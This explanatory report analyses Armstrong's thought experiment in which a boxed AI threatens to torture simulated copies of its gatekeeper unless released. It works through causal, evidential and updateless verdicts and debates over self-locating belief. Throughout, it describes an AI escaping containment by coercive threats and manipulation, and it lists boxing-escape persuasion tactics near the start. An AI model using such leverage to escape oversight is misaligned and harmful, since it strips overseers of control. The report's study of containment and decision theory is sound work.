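# A boxed AI that threatens to torture simulated copies of its gatekeeper: causal, evidential and updateless verdicts

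## The threat, and the terms used to judge it

A confined AI threatens to torture conscious simulated copies of its gatekeeper unless he lets it out, then asks him how sure he is that he is not one of the copies. The puzzle is whether he should release it. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of artificial intelligence, posed it in *The AI in a box boxes you*, published on 2 February 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI. It is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of its circumstances.

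Boxing an AI means running a powerful system in isolation, able only to exchange limited messages with a human. Isolation is meant to make even a hostile system harmless, but the system might persuade someone to release it. The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists some ways it might do so, such as offering its liberator enormous wealth, claiming that only it can prevent a catastrophe, or predicting a disaster that then happens. The entry puts Armstrong's threat among the more speculative methods. The word "gatekeeper" comes from a role-playing game that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, invented to explore the problem. One player plays the AI, and the other, the gatekeeper, can release it.

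### Two messages and a question

Armstrong's gatekeeper, Dave, talks to the AI through a crude terminal that shows only green text on black. The AI has had two chances to persuade him, a three-second exchange about the weather and a twenty-second attempt, and has failed both times. He is about to leave for a snack when it sends a last argument.

In its first message, the AI tells Dave that if he does not let it out, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him inside itself and torture each of them for a thousand subjective years, meaning years as the copy experiences them, however little time passes outside. While Dave is thinking this over, the AI adds in a second message that it will start every copy in exactly the situation he was in five minutes earlier, reproduce all his experiences since then, and torture only the copies that decide not to let it out. It then asks,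 "How certain are you, Dave, that you're really outside the box right now?"

Armstrong later added an edit asking readers to also consider the case where they know from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. Readers then can't call the threat a bluff, which would be the easiest way out. "Trustworthy" here has to mean that the AI does what it says it will do, not that it is kind.

In the first message, the AI is simply taking hostages. It treats Dave as outside the box, and the people it threatens are other people who share his memories and character. The threat's force depends on how much he cares about them, and he may not care at all. When Scott Alexander retold the story in his blog post *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), he had the gatekeeper dismiss the threat at this point.

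The second message can sway a gatekeeper who has no such sympathy. A copy that has lived through Dave's last five minutes sees the same green text and reads the same threat, so Dave cannot tell from anything he sees or remembers whether he is the man at the terminal. If he is a copy, he is the one the AI is threatening to torture. The AI has promised to spare any copy that chooses to release it, so even a thoroughly selfish man has something to lose by refusing, much as in the philosopher Adam Elga's case of Dr. Evil and his duplicate.

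The original is the gatekeeper outside the box, and a copy is a conscious simulation of him inside the AI. Neither can tell from his experience which one he is. Only the original can set the AI free, because a copy that chooses release presses a simulated button.

### When the copies exist

Armstrong's wording leaves the order of events partly open. The order matters because decision theories disagree about which facts an agent may treat as settled when choosing.

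In the post, the AI uses the future tense, saying it will create the copies if Dave refuses. Read literally, this means that no copies exist when the original Dave reads the threat, and that the AI creates them only after he has refused. Under this interpretation, called the later-copies reading, each copy lives through five minutes that are already over for the original.

Alexander, who calls the idea "simulation capture", has the AI make the copies before it issues the threat. His AI claims to be simulating a million copies of the gatekeeper. When the gatekeeper says he does not much care about copies of himself, the AI says it did all this five minutes ago, so a million simulated gatekeepers and one real one are hearing the same message. On this existing-copies reading, the number of people in the gatekeeper's situation is already fixed when he hears the threat, and only the torture is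 still to come. Vice's *The Superintelligent AI Says You're Just a Daydream* has the same timing with a trillion minds, and adds a reward of endless euphoria for each simulated being that opens the AI's box. The AI threatens the others with endless torment.

A third possibility came up in the comments on Armstrong's post. Yudkowsky had written that he always presses the reset button in such situations. Wei Dai replied that the AI could have made a stronger claim, that by the time the original gatekeeper decides, the AI has already simulated him, seen what he will do, and tortured or spared his copies accordingly. In that version, a reset comes too late to affect what happens to the copies.

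Versions of the threat also differ on whose refusal triggers the torture. In Armstrong's first message it is Dave's, and in his second it is each copy's own. Alexander's AI threatens to torture all its copies if the one person it is addressing refuses. If the copies are perfect, they will all answer as the original does, so the outcome is the same under either rule, but the rule changes what any single answer causes. Armstrong's second message is the more exact of his two, and the table follows it for the first two readings, so that each copy suffers only for its own refusal.

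| Reading | Copies at the moment the original hears the threat | What the original's refusal does to the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Later copies | None | Leads the AI to create them, after which each faces the same choice |
| Existing copies | All of them, hearing it too | Nothing, since each copy answers for itself |
| Prediction | The AI has already tortured or spared them | Nothing, since the AI has already acted on its forecast |

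### Quantities, and two kinds of gatekeeper

In what follows, N is the number of copies, T is the badness of one copy's torture, and L is the badness of the AI's release. Armstrong puts N at several million and bases T on a thousand years of torture, but he never says what the AI would do once free, so readers have to supply L themselves. Many commenters inferred from the threat itself that L must be very large.

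The fourth quantity, q, is the probability the gatekeeper assigns to the threat being genuine, meaning that the copies are real, or will be if he refuses, and that the AI will do what it has said. He sets q before he counts how many people may be in his situation, because some philosophers hold that the count should itself change the probability. Armstrong's edit about a trustworthy AI in effect sets q close to 1.

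Gatekeepers also differ in what they care about. A self-interested gatekeeper counts only what happens to himself, so if he is a copy, he counts his own torture and ignores the other copies and the outside world. An impartial gatekeeper counts every copy and the outside world, and gives equal weight to each person's suffering, including his own. Real people presumably fall somewhere between the two. The extremes are useful for separating the threat to oneself from the threat to others, because a self-interested gatekeeper responds only to the first.

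Alexander also suggests a stranger way of describing the second threat. If consciousness is a mathematical object, he writes, there may be no such thing as two copies of the same consciousness, only one stream of experience that runs on several machines at once. The gatekeeper would then be spread over the original and all the copies until the AI made their experiences differ, at which point 99.9999% of him would be in the simulation. This description replaces the probability that he is a copy with the share of him that is in the copies. Alexander makes clear that this is speculation, and the decision problem does not need it, because a gatekeeper who doesn't believe it can still be unsure whether he is the original or a copy.

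### Three ways of choosing

Under causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and updateless reasoning, an agent should maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent scores how good each possible outcome is, multiplies each score by a probability, and adds up the results. The agent then picks the option with the highest total. The three approaches differ in which probabilities they use, and updateless reasoning also differs from the other two in what the options are.

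Newcomb's problem is the usual illustration. In the version given in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. He may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right in 99% of previous cases has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that he would take only that box.

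A causal decision theorist chooses the act whose effects are best in expectation, and holds fixed whatever the act does not cause:

value of an act = sum over K of P(K) × U(act, K)

Each K is a hypothesis about how outcomes depend on what the agent does. The philosopher David Lewis called these "dependency hypotheses", and *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) uses his version to state the theory. P(K) is the agent's probability for the hypothesis given everything he has observed, and U is the utility of the result. P(K) is not conditional on the act, so his choice cannot make a hypothesis more probable. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. If p is the agent's probability that the million is there, the opaque box alone is worth $1,000,000 × p. Both boxes together are worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is, so he takes both.

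An evidential decision theorist chooses the act that would be the best news, given everything it is evidence for. The standard form of the theory is due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

value of an act = sum over S of P(S | act) × U(act, S)

Here S is a state of the world, and P(S | act) is the probability of that state given that the agent performs the act. In Newcomb's problem, taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains the million, so that choice is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty, so that choice is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The evidential agent therefore takes one box. If the predictor never errs, the two values become $1,000,000 and $1,000, as in the worked example in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017).

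Causal theorists object that a one-boxer gives up a thousand dollars to get good news about something he cannot affect. Evidential theorists answer that one-boxers almost always get a million dollars and two-boxers almost never do. They have argued about this for decades, and the boxed AI case does not settle the dispute.

The third approach began with Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. CDT and EDT both evaluate an act after the agent has taken account of what he has observed. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which is a complete plan for what to do on each possible observation. He picks the policy that is best as judged before any observation, and then follows it whatever he observes. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula that comes to this:

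value of a policy = sum over E of M(policy, E) × U(E)

E is a possible history of the world, and M(policy, E) is the probability of that history if the agent follows the policy. No observation appears in the sum.

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, updateless and evidential agents both take one box. They choose differently if both boxes are transparent and the predictor has put in the million only if she expected the agent to leave the thousand behind on seeing it. If the agent sees the million, his choice gives him no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT now agrees with CDT that he should take both. But the policy of taking both has an expected value of only $11,000, because the predictor will usually have predicted it. On the figures of MacDermott and colleagues, the policy of leaving the thousand behind whenever the million is in view is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000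 = $990,010. The updateless agent follows that policy and gives up a thousand dollars that he can see in front of him. Critics regard this as a plain mistake, while defenders accept the loss because the predictor usually fills the box only for agents who would leave the thousand behind.

Dai treats a decision as the output of a program. If several parts of the world run the same program on the same input, an agent who chooses the output chooses it for all of them. An updateless gatekeeper of this sort therefore sets a single policy for the original and every copy. MacDermott and colleagues show that this commitment is separate from ignoring one's observations, because an updateless agent could still regard an identical twin's policy as outside his control. They also point out that nobody has a formal theory of this kind of logical dependence, and Dai's own proposal leaves the matter to an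 unspecified "mathematical intuition". This gap matters less here because Armstrong stipulates that the copies are perfect.

### The running example

The calculations below use N = 1,000,000, as in Alexander's version, T = 1 and L = 1,000. Harm is measured in units of one copy's torture, so releasing the AI is as bad as torturing a thousand copies, and torturing all the copies is a thousand times worse than releasing the AI. The values of T and L, and the calculations, are original to this report.

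A self-interested original would count only the part of the damage, L, that falls on him. By convention, the example sets that part at the full 1,000, so that the same number can be used for both kinds of gatekeeper. This strongly favours refusal, since few people could be a thousand times worse off than after a thousand years of torture. A self-interested copy counts none of the damage.

If the threat is genuine, the losses are as follows.

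| Whose losses | He refuses | He releases |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested gatekeeper, if he is the original | 0 | 1,000 |
| Self-interested gatekeeper, if he is a copy | 1 | 0 |
| Impartial gatekeeper, when the original and all the copies choose alike | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The last row depends on the original and his copies choosing alike. If the original refused while every copy gave in, the AI would stay in its box with nobody to torture, and the loss would be zero. But perfect copies with the same memories, reading the same message, make the same choice as the original.

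## Whether the gatekeeper should doubt that he is outside the box

The AI's closing question is meant to make the gatekeeper count the people in his situation. With a million copies, only one of these 1,000,001 people is outside the box. To conclude from this that he is almost certainly a copy, the gatekeeper must also accept that he should consider himself equally likely to be any of them, because he cannot tell which one he is. Most of the dispute is about this assumption.

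### Why memories do not settle the matter

The gatekeeper's natural reply is that he remembers arriving at work this morning, which no copy ever did. Elga answers this kind of reply in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) with the case of O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the trunk of a car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes, he remembers no earlier awakening, but that would be true at either hour, so it is no evidence that it is 1:00.

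The gatekeeper can still trust his memories of what happened to Dave, since a perfect copy would remember it accurately, but those memories can't show that he is Dave. One commenter on Armstrong's post argued that he couldn't be a copy because the AI was still waiting for an answer and so had not yet made any. Every copy would find this argument just as convincing and wrongly conclude that he was the original.

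Elga's main case is close to Armstrong's. Dr. Evil is preparing to destroy the Earth from a battlestation on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never misleads anyone. The Force has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and the duplicate is reading the same message. The Force will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders and torture him if he doesn't. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should consider it equally likely that he is the duplicate and that he is Dr. Evil, and that he should surrender. This is the existing-copies reading with N = 1, except that surrendering saves the Earth and Dr. Evil knows the threat isn't a bluff.

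### The principle and the coin toss

Elga's general principle is about centred worlds, each of which is a possible world together with a particular person and time in it. Two centred worlds are "similar" if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres cannot tell their situations apart. The principle, which he calls Indifference, is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence, or degree of belief.

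His argument for it concerns a man named Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They duplicate him whichever way it lands, and in the morning Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe on waking:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. His credence in heads, given that he is Al, should be 10%.
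3. His credence in heads should also be 10% given that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

Claim 1 holds because Al knew the chance beforehand and has learned nothing about the toss. Claim 2 holds because the duplication happens in the same way after heads and after tails. Together they make the coin independent of who he is. If r is his credence that he is Al, "heads and Al" has probability 0.1r, and "tails and duplicate" has probability 0.9(1 − r). Claim 3 then requires

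0.1r / (0.1r + 0.9(1 − r)) = 0.1

and the only solution is r = 1/2.

Elga admits that claim 3 is controversial, and defends it with a variant in which a coin toss decides which of the two wakes. If the coin lands heads, the researchers let Al wake and put the duplicate in a coma. If it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga argues that this person has learned nothing about the coin, because someone was bound to wake in exactly this state however it landed. If he could trust his memory of being Al, he should wake up relieved to have escaped the coma, but he would feel the same relief if he were the duplicate.

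The same argument works for any pair of similar positions, so it extends to the box. If the threat is genuine and there are N copies, the N + 1 positions all get equal credence and their credences add up to 1. Each therefore gets 1/(N + 1), and

probability of being a copy = N / (N + 1)

For the running example, this is 1,000,000/1,000,001, or about 99.9999%. O'Leary's case shows that the positions need not be simultaneous, so copies that the AI makes later count too. But if the AI makes the copies later, it does so only if the original refuses, so the figure applies only if he refuses.

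### Objections to the equal split

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that the defence of claim 3 is circular. In the coma variant, they say, the man who wakes no longer knows that he is Al, but he now knows that his identity matches the result of the toss. What he should think about the coin therefore depends on how confident he was of being Al. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in heads should be the left-hand side of the equation above, with r free to take any value. If r is 0.9, for example, his credence in heads rises from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if r is 1/2, and that value of r is what Elga set out to prove.

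In an email exchange they report, Elga pointed out that he could avoid the circle by taking claim 3 as an undefended premise, provided it is plausible on its own. He finds it plausible, but they do not. They still think it reasonable to split credence equally when there is no reason to do otherwise, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. They deny only that he is logically required to split his credence equally.

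In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects to the equal split. He distinguishes risk, where there is good reason to assign a particular probability, from uncertainty, where there is not. A spin of a roulette wheel is risky, while a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain. He argues that Al's identity is uncertain and that Elga treats it as a risk. Weatherson represents uncertainty by a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Al can then treat the two positions alike by giving each the range 0.2 to 0.8, or even 0 to 1, without giving either a probability of one half.

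This also gives Weatherson a reply to claim 3. Suppose Mack rolls a die to choose which of six horses to back, and Jane, who knows nothing about horses, hears that he has won. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so she no longer has good reason to put the chance of a 2 at one in six. The result of Al's coin toss becomes uncertain in the same way once it is tied to his identity. He has no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to leave it at exactly 10%.

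Weatherson requires the gatekeeper's range of probability assignments to be symmetric, meaning that if it contains an assignment, it also contains every assignment produced by swapping positions around. A range can meet this condition even if it includes an assignment on which he is certainly the original, as long as it also includes, for each copy, one on which he is certainly that copy. His probability of being a copy could then be anything from 0 to 1, however large N is. Adding copies would not make him more confident that he is one, although he could not be confident of being outside the box either.

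Adlam (2024) goes further in *Against Self-Location*, arguing that no way of dividing credence among positions in a single world is rationally compelling. When someone is unsure how a die has landed, the physical process that settled the result can justify a probability. No such process determines whether a person is the original or one of the copies, and there is no further physical fact beyond the existence of them all. She suggests that such credences work in practice as a "caring measure", which records how much someone cares about what happens to each of the people he might be. On this view, a gatekeeper who cares equally about everyone in his situation should act as though he is almost certainly a copy, while one who cares only about the person outside the box should act as though he is certainly outside.

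Builes defends a version of the principle in *Center Indifference and Skepticism* (2024). One of his arguments, which Adlam quotes, is that anyone who favours one position must accept that his duplicate, who has the same evidence, favours it too, so the two must disagree about who is who. Adlam replies that this disagreement is a sign of error only if there is one correct credence to have, which is the point at issue.

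*Against Many Worlds* (2026) argues that neither the structure of the physical world, nor reasoning from first principles, nor past experience can justify particular self-locating probabilities, and applies this to the idea that we live in a simulation. In an August 2026 draft, *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues examine views on which people may favour some positions over others. They find such views attractive as an answer to scepticism, but report that bias leads to puzzles about deferring to known chances. Al's coin illustrates the problem. If he is 90% confident of being Al, then simply waking up in the coma variant leaves him 50% confident that a coin with a 10% chance of heads landed heads, and he could have predicted this before he went to sleep. This is some reason to find claim 3 plausible in its own right, but does not prove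 it.

If the critics are right, the gatekeeper need not be 99.9999% confident that he is a copy. But most of the AI's argument still holds, because he has no evidence that he is the original, and giving that possibility modestly more weight makes almost no difference. Suppose he thinks being the original is w times as likely as being any particular copy. With N copies, his probability of being outside the box is w/(w + N), so if there are a million copies, w must be a million for him to be even 50% confident that he is outside. He could hold that view without contradicting himself, but so could every copy, and all the copies would be misled.

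### When the AI may be bluffing

So far the argument has assumed that the threat is genuine. If it may be a bluff, the gatekeeper has to consider at least two possible worlds, one in which he is alone and one in which he has N copies. Elga's principle covers only positions in the same possible world, so it does not apply between these two. Elga rejects as absurd the stronger claim that all indistinguishable situations deserve equal credence. Anyone who accepted it would have to think himself just as likely to be a brain in a vat, in some other possible world, as to be the person he takes himself to be.

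Philosophers usually discuss this gap through the case of Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters wake her once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory between awakenings. Indifference makes the two tails awakenings equally likely, but this does not imply that all three awakenings are equally likely. *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) and *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) both warn against that inference, though both conclude that her credence in heads should be one third. The answer would be different with a biased coin.

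Two rival assumptions fill the gap. The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each possible world's prior probability by the number of observers in it who share one's present situation. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) keeps each world's prior probability and divides it among those observers. Versions of SSA differ on which observers to count, and this one counts only those in the gatekeeper's situation. Both assumptions divide credence equally among the observers within a single world, so Weatherson's and Adlam's objections apply to both.

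Take an AI that claims to have made nine copies, and suppose the gatekeeper gives this a prior probability, q, of 10%. Under SSA the threat keeps its 10%, shared among ten people, so he is a copy with probability 9%. Under SIA he multiplies each world's probability by the number of people in his situation. The bluff gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the genuine threat gets 0.1 × 10 = 1. The threat is now more likely than not to be genuine, at 1/1.9, or about 53%, and he is a copy with probability 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. In general,

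under SSA, probability of being a copy = qN / (N + 1)

under SIA, probability of being a copy = qN / (qN + 1)

| Copies claimed (N) | Prior that the threat is genuine (q) | Probability of being a copy, SSA | Probability of being a copy, SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 9% | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 1% | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 50% |

Each assumption has an awkward consequence. Under SIA, the AI can make its threat more believable just by claiming more copies, unless the gatekeeper's prior falls at least as fast as the number rises. SSA avoids that, but if the gatekeeper in the nine-copy case learns that he is the original, his credence that the threat is genuine falls from 10% to about 1%, even though the AI was going to send the original this message whether or not it was bluffing. Under SIA, the same news returns his credence to his prior of 10%.

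In the Sleeping Beauty problem, SIA gives heads a probability of one third and SSA gives it one half, and philosophers still defend both answers. Elga (2025) assigns Adelstein's *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* in *Decision Theory*, the reading list for a Princeton seminar. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends one half. If q is 1, as with Armstrong's trustworthy AI, the two formulas agree. Otherwise they can differ widely, and their effect on the gatekeeper's choice also depends on whether he pairs them with CDT or EDT.

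### A race to make copies

Elga was not entirely comfortable with his conclusion, because it meant that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". If Indifference is right, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each in the same subjective state as himself and each facing torture if it surrendered. When he read the Force's message, he should then conclude that he is probably one of those brains, and refuse to surrender. The Force could have countered with thousands of brains that faced torture for refusing, and Dr. Evil could have created millions.

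In 2010 a commenter on Armstrong's post proposed the same defence for the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper should commit to a plan that applies if he ever creates a superintelligent AI: he will have it spend a significant fraction of a galaxy's resources on simulating him in his present situation. Each simulation that refuses to release the boxed AI would get a surprise party and then a blissful life. The commenter assumed that the boxed AI had only the computing power that fits in a box about a metre across, so the rewarded copies would far outnumber the threatened ones. The commenter conceded that the plan would not help anyone who thinks the badness of torture vastly outweighs the goodness of bliss.

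The gatekeeper himself has to believe in this commitment when he reads the threat. The AI's simulated copies of him would remember making it too, and would find it just as reassuring, but only the original could carry it out. He would have to survive, build a superintelligence that obeys him, and then spend vast resources on a promise that no longer benefits him, since by then he would know that he had been outside all along. He therefore has good reason to doubt that he would do it.

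How much this doubt matters depends on the choice between SIA and SSA. Suppose the AI's threat is certainly genuine and involves a million copies, and the gatekeeper thinks there is a 1% chance that a trillion defensive copies exist at some point. Under SSA, that chance stays at 1% however many defensive copies there would be, so he is still about 99% likely to be one of the AI's copies and the defence achieves almost nothing. Under SIA, a 1% chance of a trillion copies counts for as much as ten billion certain ones, so his probability of being one of the AI's copies falls to about 0.01%.

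So the defence works well only under SIA, where the AI can use the same method against him by claiming to run more copies. Its hardware limits how many it can run inside the box, and a gatekeeper who knows the hardware can dismiss any claim above that limit. But another commenter pointed out that the AI could commit to torturing the copies later, if it escapes by some other route, with whatever computing power it has by then. The gatekeeper would then lose the advantage of a galaxy's resources over a box's, and both sides would be promising resources they do not yet have.

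If neither side sets a limit, the race faces another of Weatherson's objections. With infinitely many duplicates, equal credence gives each position a probability of zero. These probabilities add up to zero, even though the gatekeeper is certain to be in one of the positions.

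## What causal reasoning recommends

CDT evaluates an act only by what it would cause. Throughout this section q is 1, so the gatekeeper is certain that the threat is genuine. The calculations are original to this report except where a source is named.

### A gatekeeper who is sure he is outside

Suppose the gatekeeper is self-interested and certain that he is the original. He loses nothing by refusing and loses L by releasing the AI, so he refuses. Elga gives Dr. Evil a similar speech to make before the message reaches him. Dr. Evil says that he does not care about any duplicate the Force might be foolish enough to create, and that the duplicate would be no worse off than the other deluded inhabitants of the Force's laboratory.

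An impartial gatekeeper cares about the copies as much as he cares about anyone else, so it makes no difference that they have his memories. In Armstrong's first message, the AI tortures N people if the gatekeeper refuses, and giving in causes the damage L. He compares NT with L, just as he would if a kidnapper held N strangers, and CDT recommends giving in whenever the hostages' suffering is the greater harm. In the running example, he compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and releases the AI.

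For the second message, the recommendation reverses if the copies exist. Each copy now answers for itself, so the original's refusal causes no torture, and releasing the AI does harm L without preventing any. He should therefore refuse, however many copies there are. He may be sure that the copies will refuse too, since they think exactly as he does, but he doesn't cause them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* makes the same point about two psychological twins who must each decide whether to cooperate. If one cooperates, she has good evidence that her twin does too, but she doesn't cause her twin to cooperate.

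### Doubt about which one he is

Now suppose that the gatekeeper knows he may be a copy, and that the copies are already running. Their number is settled before he answers, so CDT holds it fixed. He divides his credence equally among the N + 1 people hearing the threat. If he is a copy, refusing costs him T, and if he is the original, releasing the AI costs him L:

expected loss from refusing = T × N/(N + 1)

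expected loss from releasing = L × 1/(N + 1)

Both have the same denominator, so he should release the AI when

NT > L

In the running example, the expected loss is 0.999999 for refusing and about 0.001 for releasing the AI. The selfish man who refused when he was sure he was outside now releases it, though his values haven't changed.

An impartial gatekeeper has the same threshold. If he is a copy, his answer decides only whether the AI tortures him, not what it does to the other copies. He therefore also compares a very likely T with a very unlikely L. If he then learned that he was the original, he would go back to refusing.

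Dr. Evil's surrender works this way, with N equal to 1. Elga separates what Dr. Evil should believe from how his beliefs and values should guide his action, and nearly all of his argument concerns belief. On action, Elga has Dr. Evil reason that his plans "are not worth the risk of torture". With one duplicate, this means that T is greater than L. With a million copies, T need only be greater than a millionth of L.

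CDT can still recommend releasing the AI if the gatekeeper doesn't divide his probability equally between being the original and being each copy. If he thinks he is w times as likely to be the original as to be any particular copy, he should release the AI when NT > wL, which in the running example holds for any w below 1,000. Weatherson's objection is harder to accommodate, because if the gatekeeper's probability of being a copy is a range from 0 to 1, refusing is better at 0 and releasing is better at 1. CDT then gives no verdict until he adds a rule for choosing under such uncertainty.

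### How bad the release would be

The running example sets L at a thousand tortures purely for convenience. For an impartial gatekeeper, a more realistic figure reverses the result.

Suppose that the AI, once free, would kill everyone. About 8 billion people would each lose about 40 years of life, or 3.2 × 10¹¹ years in total. Each copy's torture lasts 1,000 years. If a year of torture is as bad as a lost year of life, then T is 1,000 lost years and L is about 3.2 × 10⁸ T. Torturing a million copies amounts to 10⁶ T, so releasing the AI would be about 320 times worse than letting it torture every copy.

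Most people would say a year of torture is much worse than a year of life lost. The table shows how much worse it would have to be.

| Lost years of life equal to one year of torture | L, as a multiple of T | Verdict with a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 million | Refuse |
| 100 | 3.2 million | Refuse |
| 320 | 1 million | Evenly balanced |
| 1,000 | 320,000 | Release |

So at a hundred to one, CDT still recommends refusing, without any special theory of threats or copies. The impartial gatekeeper can accept that he is almost certainly a copy, expect a thousand years of torture, and refuse because of the small chance that he is the one person who could let the AI out. One commenter on Armstrong's post reduced the puzzle to whether the gatekeeper is willing to be tortured to save the world.

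The margin is not large, however. Armstrong's AI threatens "several million" copies, and at a hundred to one, four million would be enough to favour release. Vice's trillion simulated minds would be enough at any ratio in the table. But L would be far larger if it included everyone who would otherwise be born in future. If the gatekeeper only suspects that the AI would kill everyone, he should multiply L by the probability that it would. At one to one, he should refuse if that probability is above about 0.3%.

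These figures give a self-interested gatekeeper little reason to refuse. If he is the original and the AI kills him, he loses 40 years, which is only 0.04 T if a lost year counts as much as a year of torture. CDT would then recommend releasing the AI even if there were just one copy. Suppose instead that the freed AI would torture him for a thousand years, so that L is about equal to T. A million copies would still put him far above the threshold for release. He has a causal reason to refuse only if the freed AI would do something to him about a million times worse than what a copy would suffer, or if the copies do not exist yet.

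### When only refusal creates the copies

Under the later-copies reading, the AI makes the copies after the original refuses. The gatekeeper can no longer take their number as given, because it depends on what he, or the man he is copied from, decides. Being sure of either choice gives him a reason to make the other. If he is sure that he will release the AI, he can infer that there will never be any copies and that he is the original, so he should refuse. If he is sure that he will refuse, there will be a million copies and he is almost certainly one of them, so he should release the AI.

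Let r be his credence that he will refuse, which is also his credence that the original will. There is always one original, and with probability r there are also N copies. His probability of being a copy is therefore rN/(rN + 1) under SIA and rN/(N + 1) under SSA, which are the formulas for a possible bluff with r in place of q.

A self-interested gatekeeper is indifferent between refusing and releasing the AI when his probability of being a copy, times T, equals his probability of being the original, times L. This happens when his probability of being a copy is L/(T + L), which is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%, in the running example. He prefers to release the AI if the probability is higher than that and to refuse if it is lower.

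| Credence that he will refuse (r) | Under SIA: chance of being a copy, and preferred act | Under SSA: chance of being a copy, and preferred act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0%, refuse | 0%, refuse |
| 0.0001 | 99%, refuse | 0.01%, refuse |
| 0.5 | 99.9998%, release | 50%, refuse |
| 1 | 99.9999%, release | 99.9999%, release |

Whenever r is high enough to make release attractive, he becomes less likely to refuse and r falls. Whenever it is too low, refusal looks better and r rises. His deliberation can come to rest only where the two acts are equally good. Under SIA, this requires rNT = L, so

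resting point under SIA: r = L / (NT) = 0.001

Under SSA it requires rN/(N + 1) = L/(T + L), so

resting point under SSA: r = ((N + 1)/N) × L/(T + L), or about L/(T + L) = 0.999

Both resting points lie below 1 only if NT is greater than L. If L is greater, the gatekeeper can be certain of refusing and still prefer to refuse, so the instability disappears.

The two assumptions agree exactly when the copies already exist and q equals 1, but here they lead to 0.001 and 0.999. A gatekeeper who accepts SIA settles at a point where he will almost certainly release the AI, while one who accepts SSA will almost certainly refuse, even though both are equally confident of being copies. Under SIA, a slight chance that the original refuses is enough to make him that confident, because SIA gives weight to each of the million possible people that refusal would create. Under SSA, he has to be nearly certain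 that the original refuses.

Philosophers have discussed unstable choices of this kind since Allan Gibbard and William Harper described "Death in Damascus" in 1978. A man knows that Death will be waiting for him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death chose the city using a very reliable prediction of where he will go. If he intends to stay in Damascus, he should expect Death there and leave for Aleppo. But once he intends to leave, he should expect Death in Aleppo and stay. The ordinary Newcomb's problem is stable, because CDT favours taking both boxes whatever the agent believes about the prediction. The gatekeeper's choice is also unstable, because his intentions change how likely he thinks it is that he is a simulated copy.

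*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) offers a closer parallel, in which an agent's beliefs about its location depend on its own policy. The paper uses a version of SIA called generalised thirding, and defines a policy as ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it has no causal reason to deviate. The gatekeeper's resting points are ratifiable in this sense, but a firm intention to refuse or to release is not.

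Cooper and colleagues also restate a theorem by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein that, when every copy shares the agent's aims, the policy that looks best in advance is always ratifiable for a causal agent who uses SIA. The theorem applies to an impartial gatekeeper, whose copies share his aims. If the original and each copy independently refuse with probability r, the expected harm is (1 − r)L + r²NT, which is smallest at r = L/(2NT), or 0.0005. His causal deliberation settles on the same probability. It is half the self-interested gatekeeper's probability because, if the impartial gatekeeper is the original, he also counts the suffering of the copies that his refusal would create. The theorem does not guarantee this agreement for a self-interested gatekeeper, because his copies care about themselves and not about him.

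The two acts are equally good at a resting point, so the gatekeeper still has no basis for choosing between them. He could use a random device to refuse with the right probability. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their version of CDT works poorly for agents who cannot randomise. A gatekeeper at a terminal with two buttons may have to stay undecided until he presses one.

### A gatekeeper who may be a trial run

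The AI might also simulate the gatekeeper to test whether its threat would work, and threaten the original only if the copy gives in. If the gatekeeper is that copy, his refusal prevents the AI from threatening the original. He then has a causal reason to refuse, even though he is inside the box and cannot release the AI.

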